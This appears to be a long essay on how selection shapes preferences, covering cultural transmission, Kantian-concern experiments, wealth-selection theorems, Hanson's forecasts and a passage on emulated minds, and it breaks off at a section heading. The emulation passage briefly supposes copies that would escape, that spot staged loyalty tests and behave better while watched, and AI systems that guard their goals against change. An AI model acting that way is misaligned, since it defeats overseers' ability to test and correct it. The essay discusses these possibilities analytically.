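Genetic selection probably had little time to respond to the new crops, although culture can change much faster. Five centuries contain about 20 generations. If patient people had 2 per cent more surviving children per generation, they would have gone from half the population to roughly 60 per cent over that time.

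### Culture as a rival explanation

Vromen also remarks that culture is conspicuously absent from Robson's arguments. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier 2023) surveys models that show how much this omission could matter. In the simplest model, every parent has one child, so no trait can spread by giving its carriers more children. A parent passes on their own trait with some probability, and otherwise the child copies a random adult.

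Let q be the share of patient adults, and let τₚ and τᵢ be the probabilities that patient and impatient parents succeed in passing on their trait. From one generation to the next, q changes by

q(1 − q)(τₚ − τᵢ).

If q is 20 per cent and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the share of patient people rises to 21.6 per cent in the next generation. If the probabilities stay fixed, everyone eventually becomes patient. The equation has the same form as the one biologists use for two competing types, with teaching success in place of reproductive success. A researcher who saw only the spread of patience could easily wrongly attribute it to natural selection.

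The outcome changes if parents decide how hard to teach. Bisin and Verdier describe parents who judge their children's lives by their own values, and who make less effort when most other adults already share those values. Suppose patient parents value having a patient child rather than an impatient one at 0.6, and impatient parents value the opposite at 0.4. In the standard version of the model, each parent's chance of teaching successfully is this value multiplied by the share of adults with the other trait. The population then settles at 60 per cent patient, where both kinds of parent succeed 24 per cent of the time, so differences between people can last without genetic variation or a changing environment.

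Cultural models can also produce very different outcomes depending on their assumptions. Everyone can end up with similar values if children blend their parents' values with the average of those around them, but moderate values can disappear if parents' dislike of other values grows steeply enough as those values get further from their own. An explanation from culture therefore has to pass the same tests as one from genes. Comparing adopted children with both their biological and adoptive parents would help, as would checking whether people with the supposedly successful desire had more surviving children.

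Cultural transmission weakens the claim that a desire is genetic more than it weakens the mathematics, because many of the models work equally well if people copy whoever earns the highest material payoff. A theorist who relies on this has to show that people do choose whom to copy by material payoff, since a person can also be widely imitated for being pious or entertaining.

### Modern conditions

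A desire that was useful to foragers may be useless or harmful now that people have supermarkets, banks and contraception. This limits what anyone can infer from present behaviour. A desire that reduces the number of children people have today may still have evolved because it once increased that number.

However, this defence can excuse any failed prediction. It is more convincing when the theorist identifies in advance which condition changed and what should happen where it has stayed the same. Samuelson and Swinkels's account of temptation can meet this standard, because it implies that food in view tempts people more than food they are only planning to obtain. Experimenters can test that in people who have never hunted.

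The objection is harder to answer if the theorist claims that selection fixed preferences among particular goods. Vromen points out that Robson defines preferences over bundles of consumption goods, whereas Becker and Hirshleifer expected evolution to explain only more basic preferences. People did not inherit a ranking of modern goods such as breakfast cereals, but an inherited liking for sweetness could produce one. The theorist then has to explain which features of the new goods trigger the old desire.

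Desires may also have kept evolving after farming began. Over 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, a steady 1 per cent advantage per generation would increase the ratio of one heritable type to its rival more than 50-fold. Anyone who attributes a modern desire to foraging life therefore needs to explain why later selection did not remove it. For example, there may have been too little heritable variation, or the advantage of losing the desire may have been too small or irregular to have much effect.

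### Kantian concern in the laboratory

Alger and Weibull derived Kantian concern from a model, so experimenters could look for it in people. For *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2023), Van Leeuwen and Alger recruited 136 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Each made choices in 18 two-player games: six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved after seeing the other's choice, six trust games and six bargaining games. Participants were equally likely to get either role, so they chose what they would do in each. They also estimated what others would do. They earned €18.80 on average.

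One of the trust games shows how the design separates Kantian concern from other motives. The first player can stop, leaving both with 30 points, or invest. If the first player invests, the second can share, so that both get R points, or keep 90 and leave the first with 10. Suppose you are the first player and are sure the second would keep the 90. If you care only about what the two of you will actually get, R should not affect whether you invest, because you do not expect to receive it. R can matter to a Kantian, who also considers what would happen if both players followed the same strategy.

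For example, someone with a Kantian weight κ of ¼, who dislikes being a point ahead of the other player a quarter as much as losing a point, will stop if R is 50 and invest if R is 70. They do this even though in both cases they expect 10 points from investing and 30 from stopping, because the payoff if everyone invested is high enough to outweigh the expected loss when R is 70, but not when it is 50.

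Van Leeuwen and Alger based their main results on 112 people, after leaving out 24 whose choices gave extreme estimates. The median κ was 0.10. When they divided people into two types, both showed Kantian concern, but 62 per cent disliked being either ahead or behind, while 38 per cent disliked only being behind. With three types, 48 per cent had both dislikes, 17 per cent mainly disliked being ahead and 36 per cent disliked only being behind. Every type had a κ of roughly 0.1, and none was purely self-interested.

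The results for individuals are less uniform. For each person, van Leeuwen and Alger found the combination of motives that best explained the choices, with a penalty for each motive added:

| Motive | People whose best explanation includes it |
|---|---|
| Attitude to being ahead | 69% |
| Response to a kind first move | 40% |
| Attitude to being behind | 25% |
| Kantian concern | 19% |
| Response to an unkind first move | 14% |
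| None of these (pure self-interest) | 19% |

The first five rows overlap because one person can have several motives. Kantian concern alone was the best explanation for only five people. Eighteen games give limited information about any one person, so this method may miss weak motives. It is still a useful corrective to the result that every type is Kantian.

A κ of 0.1 is also hard to compare with the theory. The theory implies that κ should be zero if motives are hidden and people meet at random in a large population, but it could be positive if their ancestors dealt with relatives. Nobody has measured ancestral assortment, so the theory cannot predict a specific value such as 0.1. Van Leeuwen and Alger suggest using differences in migration and conflict between groups to predict how motives vary across societies, which would be a stronger test. Their experiment also cannot distinguish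 inherited Kantian concern from a habit, learned from parents, of asking "what if everyone did that?"

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, used the same data to study why people reject unfair offers. In van Leeuwen and Alger's bargaining games, rejecting an unequal offer left both players with 10 points. People accepted 96 per cent of the time when the offer gave them 40 points, but only 81 per cent when it gave them 15. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove that, in their model of bargaining, Kantian concern never makes someone reject a positive offer unless that person also feels spite, meaning that they mind being behind. But when spite is weak, stronger Kantian concern makes people both offer more and demand more.

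This fits Huck and Oechssler's explanation, in which a taste for rejecting unfair offers spreads because rejection hurts competitors. But other researchers have attributed the same rejections to anger, frustration, reciprocity or a concern for fairness. Spite is necessary only if we consider no preferences beyond those the model allows.

### Whether the models can explain anything

A theorist who can choose which preferences to allow can rationalise almost any behaviour. The theorist can explain kindness by assuming that people lived where efforts were complements, or spite by assuming that efforts were substitutes. Banerjee and Weibull's mixture of committed hawks and self-interested players lasts only if the model leaves out certain mutants.

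One reply is to allow every preference and let selection determine which ones persist. Alger and Weibull do this for the case where motives are hidden. In their model, κ depends on who meets whom, which researchers can in principle measure without looking at what people want. The other modeling assumptions still need separate evidence, particularly the assumption about whether people could see one another's motives.

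A model of someone's motives can also be checked by predicting new choices, because adding a motive can always improve the fit to choices already seen. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each person's motives from 17 of 18 games and predicted their choices in the remaining one, repeating this for every game. Random guessing would be right 20.8 per cent of the time. A model with only self-interest predicted 48.8 per cent of choices correctly, and adding attitudes to being ahead or behind raised this to 55.2 per cent. Adding Kantian concern to that second model raised accuracy only to 55.5 per cent, whereas adding responses to kind and unkind moves instead raised it to 59.1 per cent.

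These figures depend on the assumption that people are neutral towards risk. When van Leeuwen and Alger instead assumed that each extra point was worth less than the last, the estimates of κ rose to around 0.2, and Kantian concern clearly improved the predictions in the versions with one or two types. About 41 per cent of people also appeared to enjoy being ahead, although none of the types had done so before. Estimates of how much people care about one another therefore depend partly on what the researcher assumes about their attitude to risk.

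## Predicting what future competitors will want

Selection models can also predict what the winners of future competitions will want. These forecasts often measure success by wealth instead of births. In wealth-based models, a type is a way of handling money, and its fitness is the growth rate of its share of total wealth. An investor whose fortune keeps growing faster than everyone else's will eventually own nearly everything, even if he has no children, and he will then decide what other people work on.

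In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley insist that their models of competition between investors are not biological, because markets have no counterpart to genes. The investors live forever and never change their preferences. Wealth moves towards those whose decisions make it grow, and the theorist works out who ends up with it.

### How much to bet

Suppose a bettor has a 60 per cent chance of winning each round at even odds, and stakes the same share f of his wealth every time. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so over many rounds it grows at the rate

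0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

| Share staked | Average gain per round | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 0.78 |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin at the first loss | 0 |

Average wealth rises with the stake, but a few lucky winners hold most of it, as when carriers of a type shared their risks. Typical wealth grows fastest at a stake of 20 per cent. John Kelly published the general rule for finding this stake in 1956. A bettor with logarithmic utility of wealth would choose the same stake.

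Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in 1991 that investors who take too much risk might still thrive as a group, because a few of them get rich faster than the rest go broke. Suppose a million people each stake everything on separate bets. After 10 rounds about 6,000 are left, and the group has about six times its original wealth. After 27 rounds only about one is likely to remain, with 134 million times his original stake, so the group is still far ahead of people who stake 20 per cent. Once he loses, the group has nothing. Blume and Easley likewise object to the 1991 argument, pointing out that if every member's share of wealth eventually vanishes and the number of members is fixed, the group's share vanishes too.

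If the million people pooled their winnings after every round and divided them equally, they would each have almost exactly 20 per cent more each time, and staking everything would be the best policy. Logarithmic caution is an advantage only for risks that people cannot spread by pooling.

### How much to save

In a market, the odds depend on what everyone else is buying. Blume and Easley worked out in 1992 which investors win under these conditions, and they summarise the result in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Investors buy contracts that each pay 1 if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. If the market contains one investor who saves at least as large a share of his wealth as anyone else does, and who divides his savings among the contracts in proportion to the true probabilities, he eventually owns everything. Someone with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs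 and enough patience would save and invest in exactly this way.

The effect of saving alone is easy to calculate. Suppose everyone earns the same return and most people save 90 per cent of their wealth each period and spend the rest, while people who save 95 per cent start with 1 per cent of all wealth. The ratio of the bigger savers' wealth to everyone else's grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90 each period. To own half of all wealth they need to raise that ratio from 1/99 to 1, which takes

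ln 99 / ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 85 periods.

After another 85 they own 99 per cent.

Models of births predict a particular rate of time preference, because offspring born earlier reproduce sooner, but the wealth model does not. Invested money grows while its owner waits, and only spending slows that growth, so someone who saved 96 per cent would overtake both groups. Selection therefore favours the most patient people present, even if they are quite impatient.

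Firms face a version of the same problem. In 1999 Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that try to pay their owners the most valuable stream of dividends. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses is certain to bankrupt it eventually. Firms that hold back more of their earnings have some chance of lasting forever. After a long time, nearly all surviving firms may be ones that did not maximise profit for their owners.

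### How accurate to be

Suppose two investors save at the same rate and buy contracts on an event that has a 60 per cent chance each period. One knows the odds, so he puts 60 per cent of his savings on the event and the rest against it. The other thinks the chance is 50 per cent and splits his savings equally. The ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when the event happens and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when it does not. These are the gains and losses of the bettor who stakes 20 per cent, so the accurate investor typically gains 2 per cent per period on his rival. The price of the contract is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. It starts at 0.55 if they are equally rich and moves towards 0.6 as the accurate investor's share of the wealth grows, much as the estimate of someone learning the odds would.

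The 1992 result assumes that someone follows the winning rule. If nobody does, people with inaccurate beliefs may prosper. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) let investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy. He found that among investors with the same discount factor (the value they put on a benefit next period as a share of its value now), those who predict accurately drive out the rest.

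Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any economy that distributes consumption efficiently. An economy does so if its markets are *complete*, which means that people can trade contracts on every possible event. As long as total consumption also stays within fixed limits, an investor's fate depends on a survival index:

ln(discount factor) − belief error.

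The belief error is the average of ln(true probability/believed probability), weighted by the true probabilities. It is 0.020 for the investor who believes the probability is 50 per cent when it is actually 60 per cent. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

Patience can therefore make up for wrong beliefs. An investor with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.051. One who wrongly believes the probability is 50 per cent but has a discount factor of 0.98 has a higher index, −0.040. The second investor ends up with all the wealth, and the price settles permanently at the wrong level.

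Attitudes to risk do not appear in the index. In a complete market, people sell their claims to consumption in futures they think nearly impossible, and buy more in futures they think likely. Over a long enough time, the future that occurs is one in which mistaken investors have sold their claims. More risk-averse people make smaller bets, so their errors ruin them more slowly, but the outcome is the same. Logarithmic utility therefore loses much of the special status it had in 1992.

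Among equally patient investors who all learn correctly from experience, the market also selects for those who had less to learn. An investor who has to estimate five unknown quantities learns more slowly than one who assumed the values of three from the start and happened to be right, and the difference is enough to drive the slower learner out of the market.

### When the market rewards mistakes

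The argument depends on people being able to bet against each other's errors, and Blume and Easley construct a case in which they can't. Two investors with the same tastes can hold only one asset, which doubles in value each period. One of them always expects it to triple. Given their tastes, each thinks it best to save a share of his wealth equal to one-eighth of the factor by which he expects the asset to grow. The accurate investor therefore saves 25 per cent and the optimist 37.5 per cent. Both earn the same return on their savings, so if they start equally rich, the accurate investor has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth after ten periods.

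The optimist wins because his mistake makes him save. According to Blume and Easley, Sandroni pointed out that logarithmic utility with correct beliefs is still an advantage when markets are incomplete. Logarithmic utility would help here, because an equally patient investor who had it would save 35 per cent whatever return he expected, but he would still lose to the optimist. In 2006 Beker and Chattopadhyay found an incomplete market that drives out a patient investor with correct beliefs.

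If total consumption grows at a rate g, the survival index of an investor with constant relative risk aversion γ gains an extra term, (1 − γ)g. With growth of 2 per cent, a γ of 2 lowers the index by 0.02, which is as harmful as mistaking a 60 per cent chance for an even one. An investor with a γ of ½ gains 0.01 and will outlast an equally patient and accurate investor with logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley warn against treating this as a reward for taking risks, because it happens even when there is no uncertainty. People with a high γ prefer steady consumption over time, so when they expect to be richer later, they spend more now.

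A forecaster who expects fast growth, or expects people to hold assets they cannot insure, therefore cannot simply apply the 1992 result.

### Hanson's patient descendants

Hanson was among the first to treat that result as a forecast about our descendants. In April 1997 he predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", in contrast to the impatient, optimistic young men of science fiction. Bayesians are agents who revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability. He expected asexual descendants because people are finding ways to exchange information without sex. A parent that passes on all its traits, as in cloning, has no reason to discount its offspring's benefits for relatedness, so he thought such parents would win out through their longer time horizons.

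Mailing list readers asked whether Hanson meant clones, immortals or parents who design their children. He replied the same evening that the analysis is probably the same for all of them (*Re: Evolved Preferences*, 1997). He added that the models predict descendants that grow as fast as possible, unlike the wise and ancient beings of science fiction. Such descendants would be more like self-replicating machines that turn everything they reach into copies of themselves.

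One reader brought up memes, ideas that spread from person to person. Hanson replied that memes might favour even more impatience than genes do. If a host gives up something today to benefit a future host, there may be only a 10 per cent chance that the future host will carry the meme, compared with a 50 per cent chance that a child carries a parent's gene. Over a generation of 28 years, this difference raises the discount rate from about 2.5 to 8.2 per cent a year. A culture whose members often change their minds should therefore produce less patience than one that keeps its converts.

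The forecast's prediction of patience agrees with the later theorems, at least for complete markets. Its prediction of risk aversion is less secure because it depends on the special status of logarithmic utility, which those theorems weakened. Descendants who pooled their separate risks would also have little reason to be cautious about them.

### Wanting descendants

These models don't specify what patient investors will eventually spend their wealth on. Someone saving for a cathedral that his successors will build in a thousand years behaves for now just like someone saving to have a thousand heirs. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) also predicts the goal. He expects that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that they value having more descendants.

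Hanson argues that selection favours creatures that act as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans rely on a mess of habits and desires that they poorly understand. Those desires work well in the conditions that shaped them, but when conditions vary and change, a creature that knows what it is trying to achieve can work out what to do. Hanson applies this argument equally to artificial and biological descendants, and to any social order that leaves room for selection. For example, if mobs punish rule-breakers, selection will favour people who please the mob, but only as a means of having descendants.

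The models of inherited desires suggest that Hanson's prediction hasn't already come true because people have few children to learn from and often misread their evidence. Better information would reduce the right weight on inherited desires. In Rayo and Robson's model, that weight falls to 1/9 when the agent's own information is nine times as precise as the inherited information. The prediction therefore depends on descendants understanding the long-run effects of their choices much better than people do now.

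The prediction that selection will favour an explicit, abstract goal also depends on conditions continuing to change. In a perfectly stable future, selection would not replace good instincts with such a goal. Suppose a lineage guided by inherited drives grows 5 per cent less per generation for 20 generations after each major change, until selection has adjusted the drives, while a lineage that reasons everything out from an abstract goal grows 1 per cent less in every generation. Selection then favours the abstract goal if major changes are less than about 100 generations apart, and the drives if they are further apart.

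The forecast also assumes that suitable variants exist, that descendants inherit them, and that competition lasts long enough. Blume and Easley note that selection can work only on behaviour that is already present, and Armen Alchian compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. Time may be the hardest condition for humans to meet. A trait that starts with one person in a million and has a 1 per cent advantage takes about 1,400 generations to reach half the population. That is roughly 39,000 years for people, but about 116 years for software that copies itself every month.

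Hanson considers whole packages of genes and culture, because part of a package can spread while the rest declines. If someone's efforts make the colour purple more popular but leave fewer people with the habits that led to those efforts, purple will eventually decline too. He reasons the same way about altruism. A person who builds a useful bridge at the expense of his own descendants makes future bridge-builders rarer. This argument assumes that the tendency to build bridges is inherited, and it fails if other people admire the bridge and start building their own.

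### What such a future might lose

In a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the possibility that evolution might stop producing forms of life worth caring about. Humour, art and dancing, for example, may have flourished because they helped our ancestors impress mates and allies. If future competitors have easier ways to prove their abilities, those who never dance will have more time for work. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, recounts an extreme case that Bostrom also described, in which digital minds stop having conscious experiences because these do not help them compete. That could happen only if something unconscious could do the same work at least as well, and nobody knows whether it could.

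Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a global policy that changes what selection rewards. In the saving example, a tax of 5.3 per cent per period on the wealth of people who save 95 per cent would keep their wealth from growing faster than that of people who save 90 per cent. But if some of the people who save 95 per cent escaped the tax, and they started with 1 per cent of all wealth, they would own half of it after 85 periods. The policy would therefore have to reach nearly everyone and last indefinitely.

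### Whether people could stop it

Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, but land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and nobody decided that humanity should farm.

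Assadi describes three things that could prevent a repetition. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want. Separate powers could agree to ban them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as foragers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

Assadi then turns this into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that no world government will form, a 70 per cent chance that strong cooperation will also fail in that case, and a 60 per cent chance that defence will not help either. Multiplying these gives a 29 per cent chance that none of the safeguards will exist. For the result to fall below 1 per cent, each safeguard would need about a 78 per cent chance of appearing when the others had failed.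 Assadi does not offer his own estimate. The bound holds only if an evolutionary future is certain without the safeguards, and it leaves out the chance that humanity dies out first. It also concerns the power of competition in general, so a person could accept it and still doubt that our descendants will want descendants.

Cooperation sometimes works without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Cooperation is harder for rivals who cannot watch one another as closely. Each may fear that an agreement will strengthen the other, which will then make new demands, and technology for detecting cheating may develop no faster than technology for hiding it.

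Stopping selection could also do harm. Assadi cites Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state might last because no freer country would remain for comparison. Hanson thinks a government strong enough to halt evolution would risk slow decay, and he judges that risk too high. A temporary halt would achieve little. Assadi observes that even a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time left for life on Earth.

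### Other ways the forecast could fail

On the day he published his prediction, Hanson added that there may be many equilibria, and that in some of them the behaviour that produces the most descendants also serves other values. For example, if everyone refuses to marry or trade with people who neglect the arts, a person who wants descendants will practise the violin. In such a society, a forecaster could infer little about how people live from the fact that they want descendants. Hanson doubts that anyone could preserve the conditions for such an equilibrium for very long, and thinks that the equilibrium might drift.

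Future agents may also protect their goals from change. Assadi points out that an artificial system able to do nearly all human work need not age or die, could correct errors in its stored goals, and could restore an earlier version if they drifted. If one group chose the goals of the systems that made the important decisions, those goals might last indefinitely. Fixing goals would stop new variants from appearing, but existing variants would still compete. If a thousand owners fixed a thousand different goals, the systems that saved the most would still gain relative to the others.

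Assadi also suggests that technology may now be changing too quickly for selection to take full effect. In the saving example, the bigger savers' share of wealth would rise only from 1 to 2.9 per cent over 20 periods, and an equally long reversal would return it to 1 per cent. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts about particular tastes, but a weaker reason to doubt Hanson's forecast, because an explicit desire for descendants is supposed to help in every environment. Rapid change may even favour that desire, unless the future becomes so unpredictable that nobody can tell which choices lead to more descendants. Assadi adds that technological change may eventually slow, giving selection more time.

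Assadi describes an argument, which he traces to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, that if a safe refuge is possible, groups with unusual values could compete as hard as anyone until they were secure and then live as they pleased. Until then, they would save and expand exactly like groups that wanted only to reproduce. Selection would therefore favor neither kind of group over the other, and the survivors might want almost anything, provided they were willing to wait for it.

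### When to believe a forecast

The credibility of a forecast depends on how long the trait's advantage lasts and how faithfully the trait is passed on. Forecasts of patience can hold even when patience is inherited quite poorly. Over a generation of 28 years, people who save 95 per cent of their wealth each year increase it about 4.5-fold relative to people who save 90 per cent. While these savers are rare, their habit spreads as long as more than 22 per cent of their wealth goes to heirs who also have the habit. Researchers could check this by following fortunes over several generations. Patience should be less common where taxes, divorce or spendthrift children break up fortunes faster.

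Forecasters can confidently predict that competitors will have accurate beliefs only where people can bet against one another's mistakes. Anyone who predicts a particular attitude to risk should also say how fast the economy will grow and whether the competitors can pool their losses.

The prediction that descendants will consciously want descendants of their own needs a different kind of evidence, because people with other goals could be just as patient and have equally good judgement. The prediction would be more credible if people who already have this wish left more great-grandchildren than equally patient people without it, and if most of those great-grandchildren shared the wish. The forecaster would still have to explain why nobody with other goals could find a safe place to pursue them.

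## Applying the results to emulated minds

An emulated mind would start with the desires of the person whose brain it copied. To make one, engineers would scan a brain, model how each kind of cell handles signals, and run the model on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Because the engineers would need to understand only the cells, they could copy a mind without being able to choose what it wants. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulated minds would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, including desires that no longer serve a function. For example, a copy could want food and children even though it would run on electricity and reproduce when someone copied a file.

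Selection among emulated minds would begin with existing people instead of new desires. Someone would have to decide whom to scan, which of the resulting minds to run, and which copies to keep, and each choice would be between whole minds. If the best tax lawyer in the world dreads flying, so will a million copies of her. Sexual reproduction would eventually separate the dread from the talent, but copying keeps them together. Copying also passes on memories and training, which genes do not carry.

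### Hanson's scenario

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a world in which emulated minds are cheap and markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He calls the minds "ems" and all the copies of one original human a "clan". Because employers can copy the best worker for a job as often as they like, he expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans.

He told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of running the mind, plus its share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to get two productive minds to compete for the job. Training would add very little. If training costs as much as running a mind for a year, and 1,000 copies share that cost, each copy has to recover less than nine hours' running costs.

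Wages this low make selection severe. Suppose most clans produce 100 units for each computer they rent, and one clan produces 105. It can pay up to 105 in rent, and the others can't afford to keep running at that price. It could displace them as quickly as it can rent computers.

Hanson bases many of his inferences about motivation on research into which workers are productive today. He expects the typical copy to be hard-working, conscientious, agreeable and religious, and to work perhaps 12 hours a day. Interest in art, sex or parenting might weaken, but he thinks brains are too complex for engineers to remove whole human capacities. The research is only a rough guide, because a trait common among productive people need not be what makes them productive. For example, married people may be more successful because success leads to marriage.

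*Spurs*, copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it is over, would do most of the work. Hanson thinks they would regard ending as forgetting part of a life rather than as death. He also expects copies to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins. Clans would borrow money, negotiate wages and answer for their members' debts. To stay united, they would discourage members from arguing or competing, and would usually have only one member in each social setting.

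### Groups that sacrifice their members

In *The Age of Em*, copies accept short lives largely because they agreed to them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that selection would go further and favour *superorganisms*, groups of related copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

These groups' main advantage is that they can delete members freely. A group could save a worker's mind at its freshest, run a copy for one short task, delete it, and use another fresh copy for the next. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. But copies that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

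This willingness need not be a new desire. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of the philosophers questioned accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Some people would die for a cause, and might do so repeatedly if copies of them could continue their lives.

Self-interest could also lead to loyalty. Suppose A is about to split into B and C, and cares equally about both. If B can later give up 1 unit so that C gains 3, A wants B to do it. Before the split, A therefore has a reason to ensure that B and C will care about each other, even if A cares only about its own future.

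Shulman's most extreme example is a war in which a surprise attack is certain to destroy the enemy, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Individuals who feared death would not attack, but a superorganism might, since it could replace its losses with new copies. At the growth rate Hanson expects, one doubling a month, replacing them would take a little over three months. But if a third power stayed out of the war and kept growing, the winner would remain at a tenth of its former size relative to that power, unless the spoils made up the difference. And if the attack could fail and lead to the destruction of every copy, selection would not favour groups that repeatedly launched such attacks.

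### Which theorems apply to copies

The theorems on stable preferences usually assume that any rival preference can appear. But emulated minds are copied from a limited number of human minds, with whatever small changes engineers can make. A fear of death might therefore survive even if it reduces output, because there may be no equally able mind without that fear to copy.

Copying pushes assortment towards 1. If assortment is 1 and motives are hidden, the theorem predicts pure Kantian concern, and clones cooperate fully in the prisoner's dilemma. However, carriers of a new trait may not meet one another even if they share an origin. Suppose one copy in a clan of a million becomes resentful after a bad year and starts to defect. Its partners still cooperate, so it earns 4 per meeting, while copies that meet other cooperators earn 2. The resentment spreads if the clan makes its next workers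 from this copy, but ends with it if they are all made from a saved original. Assortment for the new trait is 1 only if the clan alters the saved original and the new copies work with one another.

Hanson expects most teams to combine members of different clans, which lowers the index. But he also expects firms to copy whole teams, which can produce cooperation between strangers. Suppose a firm copies a pair of workers in proportion to their joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Each worker then effectively receives half the joint payoff, which is 2 if at least one cooperates and 1 if both defect. Even a self-interested worker gains nothing by defecting if the other cooperates, and does better by cooperating if the other defects.

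Some individual risks become shared among identical copies, because the copies have the same blind spots and a new technology can make all their skills obsolete at once. The result that selection favours logarithmic caution towards shared risks then applies, provided the clan can't insure itself with other clans. It applies most clearly to events that multiply or divide the clan's resources in a single step. Because copies can reproduce at any age, selection is neutral towards risks that affect only the clan's continuous rate of growth, as in Robatto and Szentes's model.

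Training is an exception, because a clan can discard the failures. Suppose all trainees produce 100 units under one method, while under a second method half produce 120 and half produce 50. The second method has a lower average, 85. But a clan that uses it on ten trainees has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting at least one who produces 120, and it can copy that one to make all its workers. Hanson therefore expects clans to want trainees to vary a great deal in productivity and workers to vary little.

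Copying removes the discount for sexual reproduction, since a copy carries all of its original's traits. If any copy can use a later benefit, the chance that one particular copy will be deleted doesn't matter either, but population growth still does. In an economy that doubles every month, a type that keeps pace with it should value a benefit a month away about half as much as the same benefit now. Hanson expects a typical mind to run 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, so a month would feel like 83 years, and the rate of time preference would be 0.83 per cent per year of experience. A copy with a human rate of 5 per cent would be too impatient at that speed and far too patient at human speed. This calculation assumes that copies can't save. If they can, the results about investors apply, and wealth moves towards the most patient clan present, whatever its rate.

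Inspecting emulated minds could reveal their motives. If the partners themselves see each other's motives accurately, self-interest is rarely stable. Hanson thinks teammates might read the surface of one another's minds while hiding their feelings from outsiders. The results for visible motives might therefore apply within teams, and the results for hidden motives between teams.

Shulman proposes to check loyalty by examining the software and putting copies through staged situations. If a mind has a 1 per cent chance of stealing in some situation, a single trial will probably miss it, but 1,000 independent trials with fresh copies will almost certainly reveal it. The copies must not be able to recognise the test. Hanson expects copies in unusual situations to suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally, which would make their motives harder to discover.

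Copies would also know much more about the effects of their choices. In Robson and Robalino's calculation, an inborn preference for the better of two options gave a 7 per cent advantage over trying each once. If 500 copies try each option and report back, the clan will almost never choose the worse one, so the inborn preference brings hardly any advantage. This assumes clans can pass on what they learn. Hanson imagines clans coaching members with statistics from the lives of similar copies.

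### A thousand copies and one bet

Suppose each of 1,000 copies rents one computer and can take a bet at even odds. A winner gets 80 per cent more computing power and a loser loses half. Each copy needs a whole computer, so four-fifths of the winners make one extra copy and half of the losers are deleted. A copy that takes the bet therefore has a 25 per cent chance of being deleted.

If the outcomes are separate, about 500 copies win and become 900, while the other 500 lose and become 250. The clan grows to about 1,150, usually give or take 50. If one coin toss decides the outcome for everyone, the clan ends up with either 1,800 copies or 500. When the clan repeats the bet ten times, its typical size is:

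| Who takes the bet each time | Separate outcomes | One shared outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 37.5 per cent of copies | 1,730 | 1,310 |
| Everyone | 4,050 | 590 |

If each copy's bet has a separate outcome, selection favours copies that all take the bet. If one outcome decides every bet, the clan does best when only 375 of the original 1,000 copies take part, and 37.5% in each later round.

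Inherited human attitudes could be wrong in either case. A copy with a relative risk aversion of 1 towards its own computing power would refuse both kinds of bet, since one win and one loss would leave it with 90 per cent of its initial power. A copy that found a 25 per cent chance of deletion too frightening would also refuse both. Either copy would miss the chance to quadruple its clan. A copy that cared only about its average winnings would take both kinds of bet, and its clan would typically shrink when the outcome was shared.

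The best policy for the shared bet is for the copies to divide 375 to 625. Identical copies that consider the same question in the same circumstances will tend to give the same answer, so they are unlikely to divide this way on their own. A human population could do so if bold and cautious people made different choices, as Heller and Nehama suggest. A clan would have to assign roles or give each copy its own random number.

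Copies might also mistake a shared risk for an individual one. If people use a feeling of control as a sign that a risk is individual, then 1,000 copies who each examine a contract separately may all feel safe, even though they could all overlook the same clause and suffer the loss together.

### Whether employers would choose docile minds

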